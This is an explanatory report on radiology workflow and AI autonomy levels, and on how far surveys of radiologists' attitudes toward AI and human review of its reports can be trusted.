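# How radiologists want to divide work with AI, and whether a human must review its reports

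## The tasks in an imaging examination and the degrees of AI autonomy

Radiology is the branch of medicine that makes and interprets images of the inside of the body, including X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sectional pictures from X-rays taken at many angles. Radiologists are doctors who specialise in reading these images, and they mostly produce written reports that other doctors act on. Companies now offer them artificial intelligence (AI) for nearly every part of the work, from booking the scan to issuing a diagnosis that no doctor has read. Radiologists welcome some of these tools and resist others, and they disagree over whether a person must check the software's output before it takes effect. Their views depend largely on the task, so this section starts with the tasks in a single examination.

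### One chest CT, from request to report

A 64-year-old smoker has been coughing for two months. His general practitioner worries about lung cancer and requests a CT of the chest. Without AI, a radiologist or a senior technologist first checks that CT is the right test and chooses the protocol, which sets the region to scan, the radiation dose and whether to inject a dye. A booking clerk schedules the scan. A technologist (a radiographer, in Britain) positions the patient, runs the scanner and makes sure the images are usable, while the scanner's computer turns the raw signal into several hundred slices.

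The scan then joins the worklist, the queue of examinations that radiologists have yet to read. Its place there usually depends on how urgent the referring doctor marked the request and when the scan arrived. When a radiologist opens it, the viewing software arranges the slices according to a hanging protocol, a set of rules for where and in what order images appear on the screens. Departments or individual radiologists write these rules. The term comes from when staff hung films on a light box.

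The radiologist scrolls through the slices searching for anything abnormal, compares them with an older scan if there is one, and finds a 14 mm nodule in the right lung. She then has to decide what it is. Search and diagnosis are different tasks, and a radiologist can fail at either. She may miss the nodule, or she may see it and mistake it for an old scar. She dictates a report, corrects the text and signs it. Sign-off makes the report final and makes her responsible for its contents. The report goes to the general practitioner electronically, but she also telephones because a report of a possible cancer should not sit unread.

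El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, divide the path into nine stages, because they also count insurance approval and billing at one end and patient follow-up at the other. In their reading of the literature, AI researchers concentrate on image analysis and reporting and neglect the administrative stages. They rate AI for choosing the right scan at 4 to 5 on a nine-point scale of technical maturity, which means researchers have validated it in realistic clinical settings. They rate AI for approval and billing at only 2 to 3.

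Somewhere between a third and a half of a radiologist's job is something other than reading images, though the estimates are rough and use different categories. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averages two observational studies, one of 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals and the other of a single neuroradiology trainee. On average, performing and interpreting imaging studies took 66.7% of their time, choosing protocols 5.5%, and talking to colleagues and patients about 11%. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which covers every British department, has a lower estimate of 48% for reporting, with 16% spent on meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment and 10% on advising referring doctors and vetting their requests.

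### Findings and impression, preliminary and final

A report has two main parts. The findings describe what the images show, such as a 14 mm nodule with irregular edges in the right upper lobe and no enlarged lymph nodes. The impression gives the conclusion, such as probable lung cancer with referral to a chest specialist. In its standard, the American College of Radiology (ACR), the specialty's professional body in the United States, also asks for the patient's details and the relevant clinical information, according to Anesthesia Coding Alert's *ACR Lists Components of Formal Reports*.

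The ACR's practice parameter on communicating imaging findings states that an interpretation can appear anywhere in a report, not only in the impression. This seems right, since choosing which faint shadows to mention requires judgement, and so the findings section is not plain description that can safely be delegated. The same document bars non-physicians from interpreting images, even provisionally and even under a doctor's supervision, with an exception for doctors in training. The ACR adopted that rule in 2021 and names technologists and nurses in it, but software that writes the findings section raises much the same issue.

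A preliminary report goes out before the signed, definitive final report, typically when a trainee reads a scan at night and the emergency department cannot wait. The two can conflict, for example when the trainee finds no clot in the lungs at 3 a.m. and the senior radiologist finds one at 8 a.m. Under an earlier ACR guideline, quoted in *Failure to Communicate*, radiologists should report such a change as soon as possible, by a route that reliably reaches the treating doctor, and document the discrepancy in the final report.

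A draft report, which AI writes for a radiologist to edit, reject or sign, differs from a preliminary report because nobody outside the radiology department should act on it. This difference holds only as long as nobody outside the department can open the draft. A hospital that lets emergency doctors read AI drafts before sign-off is in effect issuing preliminary reports that no doctor has approved.

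### The American Medical Association's scale

The best-known scale of AI autonomy in medicine comes from billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the list of codes American doctors use to bill for their services. In January 2022 the AMA added Appendix S, which sorts software by the work it does relative to the doctor's. The panel in charge of the codes revised the definitions in May 2026, and the table follows the current text of *CPT Appendix S*.

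| Category | What the software produces | What the doctor does | A radiology product type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no derived score and no conclusion | Interprets the images and writes the report | Marks on suspicious spots in a mammogram |
| Augmentative | A new, clinically meaningful measurement, score or class | Uses it in reaching a conclusion | Estimate of blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan |
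| Autonomous, Level I | A diagnosis or a recommended action | Accepts or rejects each one | Draft report with a proposed diagnosis |
| Autonomous, Level II | A conclusion that takes effect unless someone stops it | Has a reasonable chance to stop it | Report of a normal scan, sent after a delay unless a radiologist holds it |
| Autonomous, Level III | A conclusion that takes effect by itself | Oversees performance, usually over many cases | Final report on a normal chest X-ray that no radiologist has read |

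The first two placements come from *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* by Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), who designed the scale. The three autonomous placements are analogies, and the Level II product is hypothetical. Frank and colleagues' example of an autonomous service is an automated retinal test for diabetic damage. Levels II and III fit a radiology report somewhat loosely, because their definitions concern actions in a patient's care, while a report is information on which someone else acts. Frank (2022) labels the three levels "with approval", "with override" and "full".

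These terms can mislead. The AMA calls a product "autonomous" even at Level I, where a doctor must accept or reject every recommendation before it can affect a patient. Autonomous reporting goes much further, with AI issuing a final report on an examination that no radiologist has read. Radiologists also use "assistive AI" more broadly than the AMA does, to mean any software whose output a radiologist considers before deciding and signing. This includes the first three rows of the table.

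The scale governs payment and does not rank products by accuracy or danger. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* gives confusion between the assistive and augmentative categories as one reason for the revision. Even a correct classification does not guarantee a fee. The ACR advises its members that measuring a lung nodule is part of reading a chest CT, so a practice cannot charge extra when software does the measuring.

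The scale also leaves out much of the workflow, including booking software and hanging protocols, because it covers only output that is useful in diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. Worklist triage, where AI reorders the queue so that radiologists read suspected emergencies first, is hard to classify because it offers no final diagnosis but moves other patients down the queue without anyone's approval.

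### Approving each output or monitoring the system

A human in the loop is a person who must review and approve each AI output before it takes effect. Monitoring a system is a different job, although hospitals and vendors may call both "human oversight".

Suppose software processes 200 chest X-rays a day and classes 80 of them as normal. With a human in the loop, a radiologist opens all 80 and signs each report. With monitoring, the 80 reports go straight out, and a radiologist rereads perhaps 20 a week and tallies the misses. If a new X-ray machine makes the software less accurate, the tally should show it in time, but that doesn't help a patient whose tumour the software has already missed. Requiring approval could have saved that patient, but a radiologist would have to examine every image and might still miss the error. As Langlotz points out in Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape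 Radiology*, reviewers have to evaluate one AI decision after another when the vast majority are correct.

Level II falls between the two, and its exact position depends on staffing. A radiologist with time to look at each alert is close to approving each output, but when a radiologist has a backlog of 150 scans, outputs go through because the radiologist hasn't objected.

The AMA has changed its definition of Level III. The 2025 edition of its *Appendix S* required only that a doctor who disagreed with the software take the initiative to contest its action. The 2026 text adds a duty to oversee the software and review its performance, but this monitoring still falls well short of approval.

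### Measuring accuracy

Arguments about whether software may work unsupervised depend on a few measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Software classes the scan as normal | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease (100 / 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the software flags (90 / 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of healthy patients it classes as normal (720 / 900, or 80%). Negative predictive value is the share of "normal" results that are correct (720 / 730, or 98.6%).

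For a patient who has just received a normal result, the negative predictive value is the number that matters. It is also the easiest to misuse, because it changes with prevalence. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a screening clinic where 1% of people have the disease, 792 of 793 normal results are correct, and the negative predictive value rises to 99.9%. On a hospital ward where 40% of patients are ill, 480 of 520 normal results are correct, and it drops to about 92%. In the screening clinic, a program that classed every scan as normal without analysing it would reach 99%, with a sensitivity of zero. A vendor's negative predictive value therefore means little without the sensitivity and a description of the patients the vendor tested.

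A reader, human or AI, can raise sensitivity by flagging more scans, but this lowers specificity because more healthy people are flagged too. In a study of prostate MRI described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), 61 readers working without AI had a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 46.7%, so they flagged more than half of the cases without significant cancer. With AI, sensitivity rose to 96.8% and specificity to 50.1%. A lower threshold for flagging cases cannot explain this result, because it would have reduced specificity.

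### More scans, too few radiologists, and Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though according to The New Republic he allowed that "it might be 10 years", a period that has now passed.

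Radiologists are in short supply. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that the number practising in the United States has grown by about 10% in a decade. ACR researchers found growth of 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Average pay had reached $571,000 in 2025, and a recruitment site listed 7,469 open posts in May 2026. The ACR researchers do not expect the shortage to end soon. They project that demand for imaging will grow by 17% to 25% by 2055, depending on the type of scan, while the workforce will grow by 20.9% if radiologists keep leaving at the rate seen since the pandemic.

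The shortage is worse in Britain, where the Royal College of Radiologists puts the shortfall of consultants at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030. In the latest year, CT, MRI and other complex imaging grew by 9% in England, while the British consultant workforce grew by 4.3%. About four in five heads of department know of patients whose condition worsened because staff shortages caused delays.

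Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and misjudged the speed of change, though The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* notes that he stands by the general direction. Gans, an economist who was present in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about what the technology would do from his prescription that radiologist training should stop. The vacancies count against the prescription, but they are weaker evidence about how well software reads images, because Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a study only if a licensed physician performs the final read. A hospital that trusted its software completely would still need a radiologist in order to be paid, so employment partly reflects the requirement in dispute.

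That requirement also limits how much AI can reduce radiologists' workload. Langlotz projects that AI could cut the hours radiologists need for a given volume of work by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%, and expects growth in imaging to absorb the saving. Many of his inputs are his own estimates because published measurements are lacking. He estimates that triage saves 1% of interpretation time, while software that detects abnormalities saves 5% on X-rays and nothing on other scans. Draft reports save 20%. The other large saving in his projection comes from removing radiologists entirely from the reading of half of mammograms and 40% of X-rays. British experience so far fits the lower end of his range. Three-quarters of departments use AI and over half use it to help interpret images, but nearly three-quarters of those using it for interpretation told the Royal College that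 it has had no effect on their workload.

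## What radiologists say they want from AI, and how far the surveys can be trusted

Radiologists who answer surveys mostly want AI to help them find abnormalities, and few would let it work without a doctor checking the result. Researchers have found this in several countries since 2018, but usually fewer than one in ten of the people they invited replied. The researchers also often asked respondents what they expected to happen, which may differ from what they wanted. Some tasks, including booking scans and arranging images on the screen, hardly appear in the questionnaires.

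### Which tasks radiologists choose

The European Society of Radiology (ESR) has surveyed its members on AI at least three times. In late 2018, Codari, Melazzini and colleagues asked them to choose from a list up to three uses of AI that were "more relevant as aids to radiological profession" (*Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*, 2019). Zanardo, Visser and colleagues repeated the question in early 2024 (*Impact of AI on radiology*, 2024).

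| Use of AI | 2018 (675 respondents) | 2024 (572 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting disease in people without symptoms (screening) | 60% | 52% |
| Processing images after the scan | 36% | 47% |
| Optimising the scan protocol | 19% | 40% |
| Staging cancer | 47% | 36% |
| Supporting structured reports | 28% | 28% |
| Measuring signs of disease | 38% | 27% |
| Detecting incidental findings | 23% | 26% |
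| Characterising or diagnosing a lesion in a patient with symptoms | 27% | 23% |
| Prognosis | 9% | 5% |

Screening ranked first both times, while diagnosing lesions in patients with symptoms ranked near the bottom. Respondents could pick only three uses and may have cared more about others, so the low figure doesn't show that they opposed AI diagnosis. The list also had no option for respondents who wanted none of the uses.

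Support for protocol optimisation doubled between 2018 and 2024, but this may be more because the mix of respondents changed than because radiologists changed their minds. In 2018, 98% of respondents were radiologists or trainees. In 2024 only 76% were, partly because the organisers had brought in radiographers, who run the scanners and so have an interest in protocols. If all 135 of the other respondents in 2024 chose protocol optimisation, then 21% of radiologists and trainees did, barely more than in 2018. That assumption is extreme, but it is consistent with the published totals.

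*An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) asked radiologists and trainees in 54 countries, "How can AI help diagnostic radiology?" About four in five chose a second reader, meaning software that marks or scores the same images the radiologist reads, and 77% chose workflow optimisation. 47% also chose partial replacement of radiologists. The share choosing full replacement is 1% in a table but 3% in the text. One respondent in ten saw a role for AI only in workflow.

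Everlight Radiology, a British company that reads scans remotely, surveyed 708 radiologists in 50 countries and got similar answers. According to HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists*, 78% regarded AI as support or a "second set of eyes", and 83% saw a use for it in administrative work. Administrative work could mean booking, billing or chasing missing forms, so the 83% figure is little help to a department deciding which of these tasks to give to AI.

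Radiologists can like the idea of AI as a second reader without having much confidence in it. In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025), 17 radiologists rated their confidence in AI as a companion reader at 5.4 out of 10 on average, although one was "quite happy to use AI as a second sieve".

### Expecting, wanting, using and accepting

A radiologist may expect AI to report scans alone while hoping that it never does. In *A survey on practitioners' attitudes toward artificial intelligence in radiology*, Orešković, Snoj and colleagues (2023) asked 212 radiologists and trainees in Croatia and Slovenia about expectations and preferences separately. They found that 45% expected AI to assess some examinations independently within ten years, but only 13% would let an unsupervised AI assessment determine their own patients' treatment. Either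 figure could accurately be reported as radiologists' opinion of autonomous AI, although the first measures what they expect and the second what they would accept.

The ESR's question on this subject is harder to use because it asked members to predict whether patients would "mostly accept a report from AI applications without supervision and approval" by a doctor within five to ten years. A radiologist who would gladly hand over normal chest X-rays to AI could still answer no. The share who answered no fell from 55% in 2018 to 48% in 2024. Their forecast looks sound, since only 20.4% of patients in a survey described in AuntMinnie's *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader* would accept AI as the sole reader.

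Two other surveys come closer to asking what radiologists themselves would accept. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) cites an ACR survey in which over 90% of respondents would not trust AI for autonomous use. The other is an informal poll in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which held a debate on chest X-rays at its December 2025 meeting. According to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% agreed with Warren Gefter, a retired chest radiologist, that AI is not good enough for totally autonomous interpretation, while 31.6% sided with Saurabh Jha, who thinks it is. RSNA does not give the number of votes, which could be as few as 19, since a split of 13 to 6 would produce those percentages.

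The poll also made voters choose between two speakers who disagreed less than the question implies. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports that Gefter accepted that AI does well at narrow jobs such as identifying normal X-rays. A vote for him was therefore not necessarily a vote against letting AI report normal examinations. The debate audience thought wide-ranging autonomy was perhaps 20 years away, but this is again what they expect rather than what they want.

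Researchers at Yale asked 52 radiologists and clinical fellows about using AI to put reports into plain language for patients. Just under half were in favour if a radiologist checked the result, and 23% if nobody did, according to Health Imaging's *Do large language models help or hinder workflows related to radiology reports?* Support fell by about half even though a radiologist would already have made the diagnosis. But the 23% is about a dozen people at one institution.

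Review can matter so much to radiologists because many trust the software only when it agrees with them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists about a program that looks for bleeding inside the skull. About half (50.8%) trusted its output when it agreed with their own reading, and two (3.1%) trusted it when it did not. A second reader can correct a radiologist's mistake only by disagreeing, so radiologists who trust the program only when it agrees would gain little from using it as a second reader. But their distrust may have been justified, since fewer than a third thought the program correctly identified most haemorrhages.

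Figures on AI use are the easiest to find but the weakest evidence of what radiologists want, because radiologists can only use what their hospital has bought. In the ESR's 2024 survey, 48% were using AI in clinical practice, but only 9% knew of a dedicated AI budget in their department. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed members of the Society of Breast Imaging, an American specialist body, and found that 55.6% used AI to help detect abnormalities. Respondents named cost (71.5%) and lack of trust (63.3%) as barriers to adoption. A radiologist who doesn't use AI may therefore distrust it or work at a hospital that can't afford it.

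The table below arranges the answers by task. An empty cell means that none of the surveys covered here asked.

| Task | Expect | Want or value | Use | Would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | | | | |
| Workflow or administration in general | 77% (Huisman and colleagues) | 83% (HealthExec, on Everlight) | | |
| Optimising the scan protocol | | 40% (Zanardo and colleagues) | | |
| Worklist triage | | | 16% (Becker and colleagues) | |
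| Image display | | | | |
| Drafting the report | | 28%, for structured reporting (Zanardo and colleagues) | 3%, language models for image annotation and reporting (Zanardo and colleagues) | |
| Rewording the report for patients | | | | Just under half with a radiologist's check, 23% without (Health Imaging, on Yale) |
| Finding abnormalities | About 80%, as second reader (Huisman and colleagues) | 52%, in screening (Zanardo and colleagues) | 56% of breast radiologists (Nenow and colleagues) | |
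| Making a diagnosis | | 23%, in patients with symptoms (Zanardo and colleagues) | | |
| Reporting without review | 45%, for some examinations (Orešković and colleagues) | | | 13% (Orešković and colleagues); 32%, chest X-rays, informal poll (RSNA) |

None of these surveys covers every task, and the percentages in different rows come from different people answering different questions. The 83% for administrative help and the 52% for finding abnormalities, for example, don't show that radiologists want administrative help more, because Everlight's respondents could approve of every option while the ESR's had to choose between options.

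The gaps are largest at the two ends of the workflow, image display and report drafting. The closest evidence on display is an experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*, in which breast radiologists preferred to see AI marks after finishing their own reading. This doesn't show whether they want software to arrange their screens. On drafting, Eren Güzel and Bozer (2025) list the lack of a question about AI-written reports as a limitation of *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Perspectives Among Turkish Radiologists*. Some ESR members in 2022 reported using AI for "primary interpretation", which Becker and colleagues describe as potentially replacing the radiologist, but the members' answers don't show whether a radiologist then read the scan.

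Two more surveys could fill some of the cells. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine planned to publish a survey of its members in the first quarter of 2026, covering use, barriers and financial return from the radiologist's perspective (SIIM, 2026). Those topics would add to the "use" column but probably not to "would accept". The German technologists' association DVTA advertised another survey to its members, about which AI features radiologists and radiographers find helpful or unwelcome. Its examples range from sorting urgent cases to creating structured reports.

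### Knowledge, experience and seniority

Radiologists who know more about AI tend to be more willing to use it. Among 244 Turkish radiologists, Eren Güzel and Bozer found a correlation of 0.64 between self-rated knowledge of AI and willingness to use it in daily work (1 would be a perfect correlation). *Artificial Intelligence Integration in Radiology in Saudi Arabia* (Alamoudi and Abdallah, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between knowledge and favourable attitudes. People who like AI are also more likely to read about it, so these correlations don't show that courses on AI would win over doubters.

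The Turkish figures on formal training are less encouraging. Among respondents who had used AI, training correlated only weakly (0.175) with how reliable they thought AI was. Eren Güzel and Bozer report a P value of 0.006, but a correlation that small among 93 users gives a P value of about 0.09, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

Radiologists who know the most about AI seem to expect to hand over some of their work to it, without being especially worried. In a survey by Huisman and colleagues, basic knowledge of AI raised the odds of fearing replacement by 56%, while advanced knowledge lowered them by 57%. Yet respondents with advanced knowledge had four times the odds of expecting AI to replace radiologists partially.

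Huisman and colleagues reported that 38% of respondents feared being replaced by AI. That figure combines the 13% who answered "yes" to "Do you think the diagnostic radiologist's job is in danger due to AI?" with the 25% who answered "maybe". Of that combined group, 82% thought AI would change the radiologist's role without replacing it. In a 2021 survey of Italian radiologists, summarised in *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, 88.9% were not afraid of losing their jobs to AI. The Italian society also supplied a quarter of Huisman's respondents, so differences in how the surveys worded the question and counted the answers probably explain much of the gap.

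Radiologists who have used AI disagree about how useful it is. In a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, summarised in the same review, 85% of those who did not use AI saw potential benefits. Among those who did, 30% found it decisive and 27% ineffective. In Turkey, 76.6% of respondents believed AI would reduce their workload, although 62% had never used it. But of the 185 ESR members who were using AI for diagnostic tasks in 2022, only 22.7% had seen a reduction in workload and 69.8% had not, although three-quarters considered its findings reliable.

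Seniority has a smaller and less consistent effect. In Huisman's survey, each additional ten years of age lowered the odds of fearing replacement by 23% and the odds of an open and proactive attitude to AI by 22%, perhaps because older radiologists expected to retire before AI affected them. Orešković and colleagues found no substantial variation with age, and Alamoudi and Abdallah found none between professional groups. Trainees are not obviously more fearful either. In *Radiology Residents’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 3,666 trainees in China, 30% thought AI would reduce demand for radiologists, close to the 28% of ESR respondents in 2024 who expected fewer jobs.

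*Radiologists’ perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in emergency radiology* (Centini, Fedorov and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2025) found that 54% of 57 respondents believed their junior colleagues trust AI more. This is an impression of colleagues, not a measurement of trust. About half of the respondents were at least somewhat comfortable relying on AI themselves, and a third were uncomfortable.

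### Changes since 2018

The ESR surveys of 2018 and 2024 share 15 questions, which makes them the best available comparison over time. The share of respondents using AI in clinical practice rose from 20% to 48%, while the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 32% to 20%. The share expecting AI to reduce the work of reporting fell from 38% to 32%, and the share expecting it to increase that work rose from 37% to 47%.

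Zanardo and colleagues see no substantial change in whether radiologists think patients would accept AI-only reports. They count a difference as notable only if the two surveys' margins of error do not overlap, which is stricter than necessary. The share answering no fell by 7.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But a different mix of respondents could, as with protocols.

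There is no comparable series after early 2024, and surveys can be older than their publication dates suggest. Nenow and colleagues published their survey of breast radiologists in February 2026 but sent out the questionnaire in May 2024. Opinions on AI drafting may be especially outdated. In the 2024 ESR survey, fewer than 5% of respondents often used large language models, the type of AI that writes text. Most of those who used them at all did so for research or scientific writing, so few respondents can have judged draft reports from experience.

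### Who answers

| Survey | When | Respondents | Invited | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codari and colleagues (ESR) | Nov–Dec 2018 | 675 | About 24,000 | 2.8% |
| Huisman and colleagues | Apr–Jul 2019 | 1,041 | Open link | 2.2% to 13.7%, by national society |
| Becker and colleagues (ESR) | Jan–Mar 2022 | 690 | 27,700 | 2.5% |
| Orešković and colleagues | Published 2023 | 212 | 631 | 34% |
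| Zanardo and colleagues (ESR) | Jan–Mar 2024 | 572 | About 28,000 | 2.0% |
| Nenow and colleagues | May 2024 | 162 | 2,264 | 7.2% |
| Centini and colleagues | Oct 2024–Aug 2025 | 57 | About 5,000 | 1.1% |
| Eren Güzel and Bozer | Jan–Mar 2025 | 244 | Open link | Unknown |

The usual margin of error makes such surveys look much more precise than they are. Suppose 80% of the 162 breast radiologists who answered Nenow and colleagues' survey said that AI should never report alone. The standard formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 162), or about 6 percentage points, which suggests a range of 74% to 86%. But the formula is valid only for a random sample of the society's members, and these 162 chose to reply.

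Without that assumption, we know only that about 130 of 2,264 members hold the view and 32 do not. The other 2,102 did not answer. The share of all members who hold the view could be anywhere from about 6% (130 / 2,264), if none of those 2,102 hold it, to about 99% (2,232 / 2,264), if they all do. Neither extreme is plausible, but even a moderate difference between those who answered and those who did not could change the result substantially. If the members who did not answer hold the view half as often as those who did, the true share is 43%, a minority, compared with about 80% of those who answered.

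A higher response rate narrows the range, but it can still be wide. About a third of those invited to a survey in Croatia and Slovenia replied, and 13% of respondents said they would accept unsupervised AI readings for their patients. If we assume nothing about those who didn't reply, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 4% to 71%.

Repeating a survey does not remove bias if the same kind of people answer each time. In another survey of Society of Breast Imaging members, about 47% of the 215 respondents had implemented AI for cancer detection, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. Chance could explain the difference from Nenow's 55.6%. But if members interested in AI were more likely to answer both surveys, both figures are too high.

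Interest in AI probably affects who replies. Becker and colleagues think it likely that their respondents had a special interest in AI, and 40% of them had used it in clinical practice. Recruitment methods also skew the samples. Huisman and colleagues recruited 30% of their respondents through social media and personal networks, and Eren Güzel and Bozer relied partly on WhatsApp groups. Centini and colleagues collected email addresses from recent papers in radiology journals, and 91% of those who answered worked in academic hospitals. We can learn little from such a survey about radiologists who read emergency scans overnight in small-town hospitals and have never published.

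Zanardo and colleagues suggest that the low response rate indicates no relevant fear of AI among ESR members, because worried members would probably have used the survey to express their concerns. This argument is weak. Radiologists who dread AI and those who find it boring may both ignore the survey, and the 98% of members who did not answer could include many of each.

Enthusiasts probably inflate the figures for use of AI and willingness to use it, but the effect on the figures for autonomous reporting is uncertain, because radiologists who strongly oppose it also have a reason to reply. Radiologists' reluctance to accept unsupervised AI is still among the more credible findings, since it appears in both the ACR's survey and the Croatian and Slovenian survey, which had by far the highest response rate in the table. The exact percentages are much less credible.

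### Sponsors and professional interest

In Everlight's survey, 81% of respondents strongly agreed that AI cannot replace their skills and training, and 85% believed that AI improves productivity. Both results suit the company, which sells radiologists' services and would benefit if its radiologists worked faster. The results may still be accurate, but HealthExec gives no response rate, and a commercial survey without one is weak evidence.

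Academics who run surveys can have financial interests too. Zanardo and colleagues received no specific funding, but Visser discloses phantom shares (a financial stake that tracks a company's share price) in Contextflow and Quibim. Such links are common among people who know enough about AI to write the questionnaire, and disclosure lets readers take them into account.

Radiologists know the work better than anyone, but their income and standing depend on whether software should do it without them. In the 2021 Italian survey, 60.3% saw a risk that AI would diminish their reputation relative to other doctors, so they may worry more about status than unemployment. Of the 41 Turkish respondents who reported disagreements between AI and a radiologist, 37 considered the radiologist's interpretation the valid one. They may have been right, but they were judging their own profession. Other professions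 also favor their own side. In SIIM's survey of 93 hospital imaging directors and administrators, 79% named imaging directors as the main champions of AI purchases.

Self-interest can also be a legitimate reason for caution. In the 2024 ESR survey, 45% of respondents thought radiologists alone would bear legal responsibility for AI's output, and only 12% thought developers would. Someone who expects to be held responsible for a report has good reason to want to read it first. By contrast, 61.1% of the Turkish respondents assigned responsibility for AI errors mainly to software developers. Asking radiologists about autonomous reporting twice, once with the radiologist liable and once with the manufacturer liable, could show how much of their resistance is about patients' safety and how much is about blame.

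A head of department can get better information than any of these researchers because she can ask everyone. Suppose that 18 of her 20 radiologists reply and 14 would let AI draft reports on chest X-rays. Whatever the other two think, support is between 70% and 80%. She can also ask about each task separately, and ask whether a radiologist must review the software's output before it takes effect. The answers should be anonymous, since staff may otherwise tell her what they think she wants to hear.

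## Scheduling, worklist order and image display

Booking scans, ordering the worklist and arranging images on a screen affect when a radiologist sees a scan and what she can compare it with. Although none of these jobs produces a diagnosis, a mistake by software doing them can delay or distort one without showing up in any report.

### What the software does

Booking software estimates how long each examination will take and how likely the patient is to miss it, then schedules the scanner accordingly. Rota software forecasts how many scans will arrive and assigns staff to shifts.

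Other software reads the doctor's request and suggests which scan to do or which protocol to use. El Rai and colleagues describe a test of the ACR's tool for choosing a scan. The correct guideline was among the tool's first three suggestions for 98% of simple queries but only 86% of requests from real practice. Someone still has to pick from the three.

Some worklist triage software only moves the scans it flags as urgent up the list, while other software ranks the whole list, so scans that look normal go to the bottom.

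Conventional hanging protocols, the rules for arranging images on screen, depend on the images' text labels. Scanners and hospitals label the same kind of image differently, so the rules often fail on scans from elsewhere. AI can recognise the body part and type of image from the picture itself, fetch an earlier scan of the same region and align the two so that they scroll together. *Promises of artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* (Olthof, van Ooijen and Rezazade Mehrizi, 2020) describes a product that goes further and shows the changes between two brain MRI scans as a colour map.

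### Why vendors built detection tools first

Rezazade Mehrizi, van Ooijen and Homan (2020), in *Applications of artificial intelligence (AI) in diagnostic radiology*, counted 269 products from 99 companies in August 2019. Of these, 42% highlighted suspicious areas and 28% took measurements or extracted other features from the images. Only 1% summarised patients' histories or prioritised cases, and a few helped with scheduling. Olthof and co-authors found a similar pattern in neuroradiology, where 34% of the functions offered marked findings or changes and 11% dealt with workflow and triage.

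Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of start-ups in the market, which often built whatever the available data and technology made feasible. Breast screening, for example, produces huge numbers of similar images, which is why many companies worked on breast imaging. A booking tool has to connect to each hospital's own appointment and staffing systems, so it is harder for a small company to build and sell widely.

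AI tools still seem to serve detection and triage better than everyday administration. By about the start of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared nearly 1,000 medical AI algorithms, two-thirds of them for radiology, according to Health Imaging's *Clinicians want AI to show its work*. That count is a poor guide to the number of booking and rota tools, because American law does not treat purely administrative software as a medical device. But Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) reports that far fewer tools address radiologists' daily inefficiencies than help with diagnosis and triage. In the same article, Langlotz warns that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which of its detections are real.

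### What British departments use

In its 2025 census, the Royal College of Radiologists found that 75% of departments use AI in some way, up from 69% in 2024. The workload columns below cover only the departments that use AI for the purpose in question.

| Use of AI | Departments using it | Less work | No change | More work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying features on scans | 58% | 13% | 73% | 15% |
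| Acquiring images | 41% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Prioritising scans | 26% | 23% | 70% | 8% |
| Staff rotas | 13% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 76% | 0% |

The College announced these results in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, under a heading that says AI reduces workload the most in administration. That claim is true only if drafting reports counts as administration. AI for appointments has the lowest share of departments reporting less work, and AI for rotas has increased work in more departments than it has reduced it. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* misreports the census further by saying that AI reduces workload the most for rotas.

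The percentages for the rarer uses also come from very few departments. The census found recruitment freezes in 52 English trusts, or 39%, which implies about 133 trusts in England. England supplied over 80% of the data, so there can't be many more than 166 departments in total. At most about 18 of them use AI to draft reports, and the 24% of those that report less work amount to about four departments. For rotas, the gap between "more work" and "less work" is about two departments. These numbers are too small to support a national policy of buying administrative AI, although they don't count against trying it.

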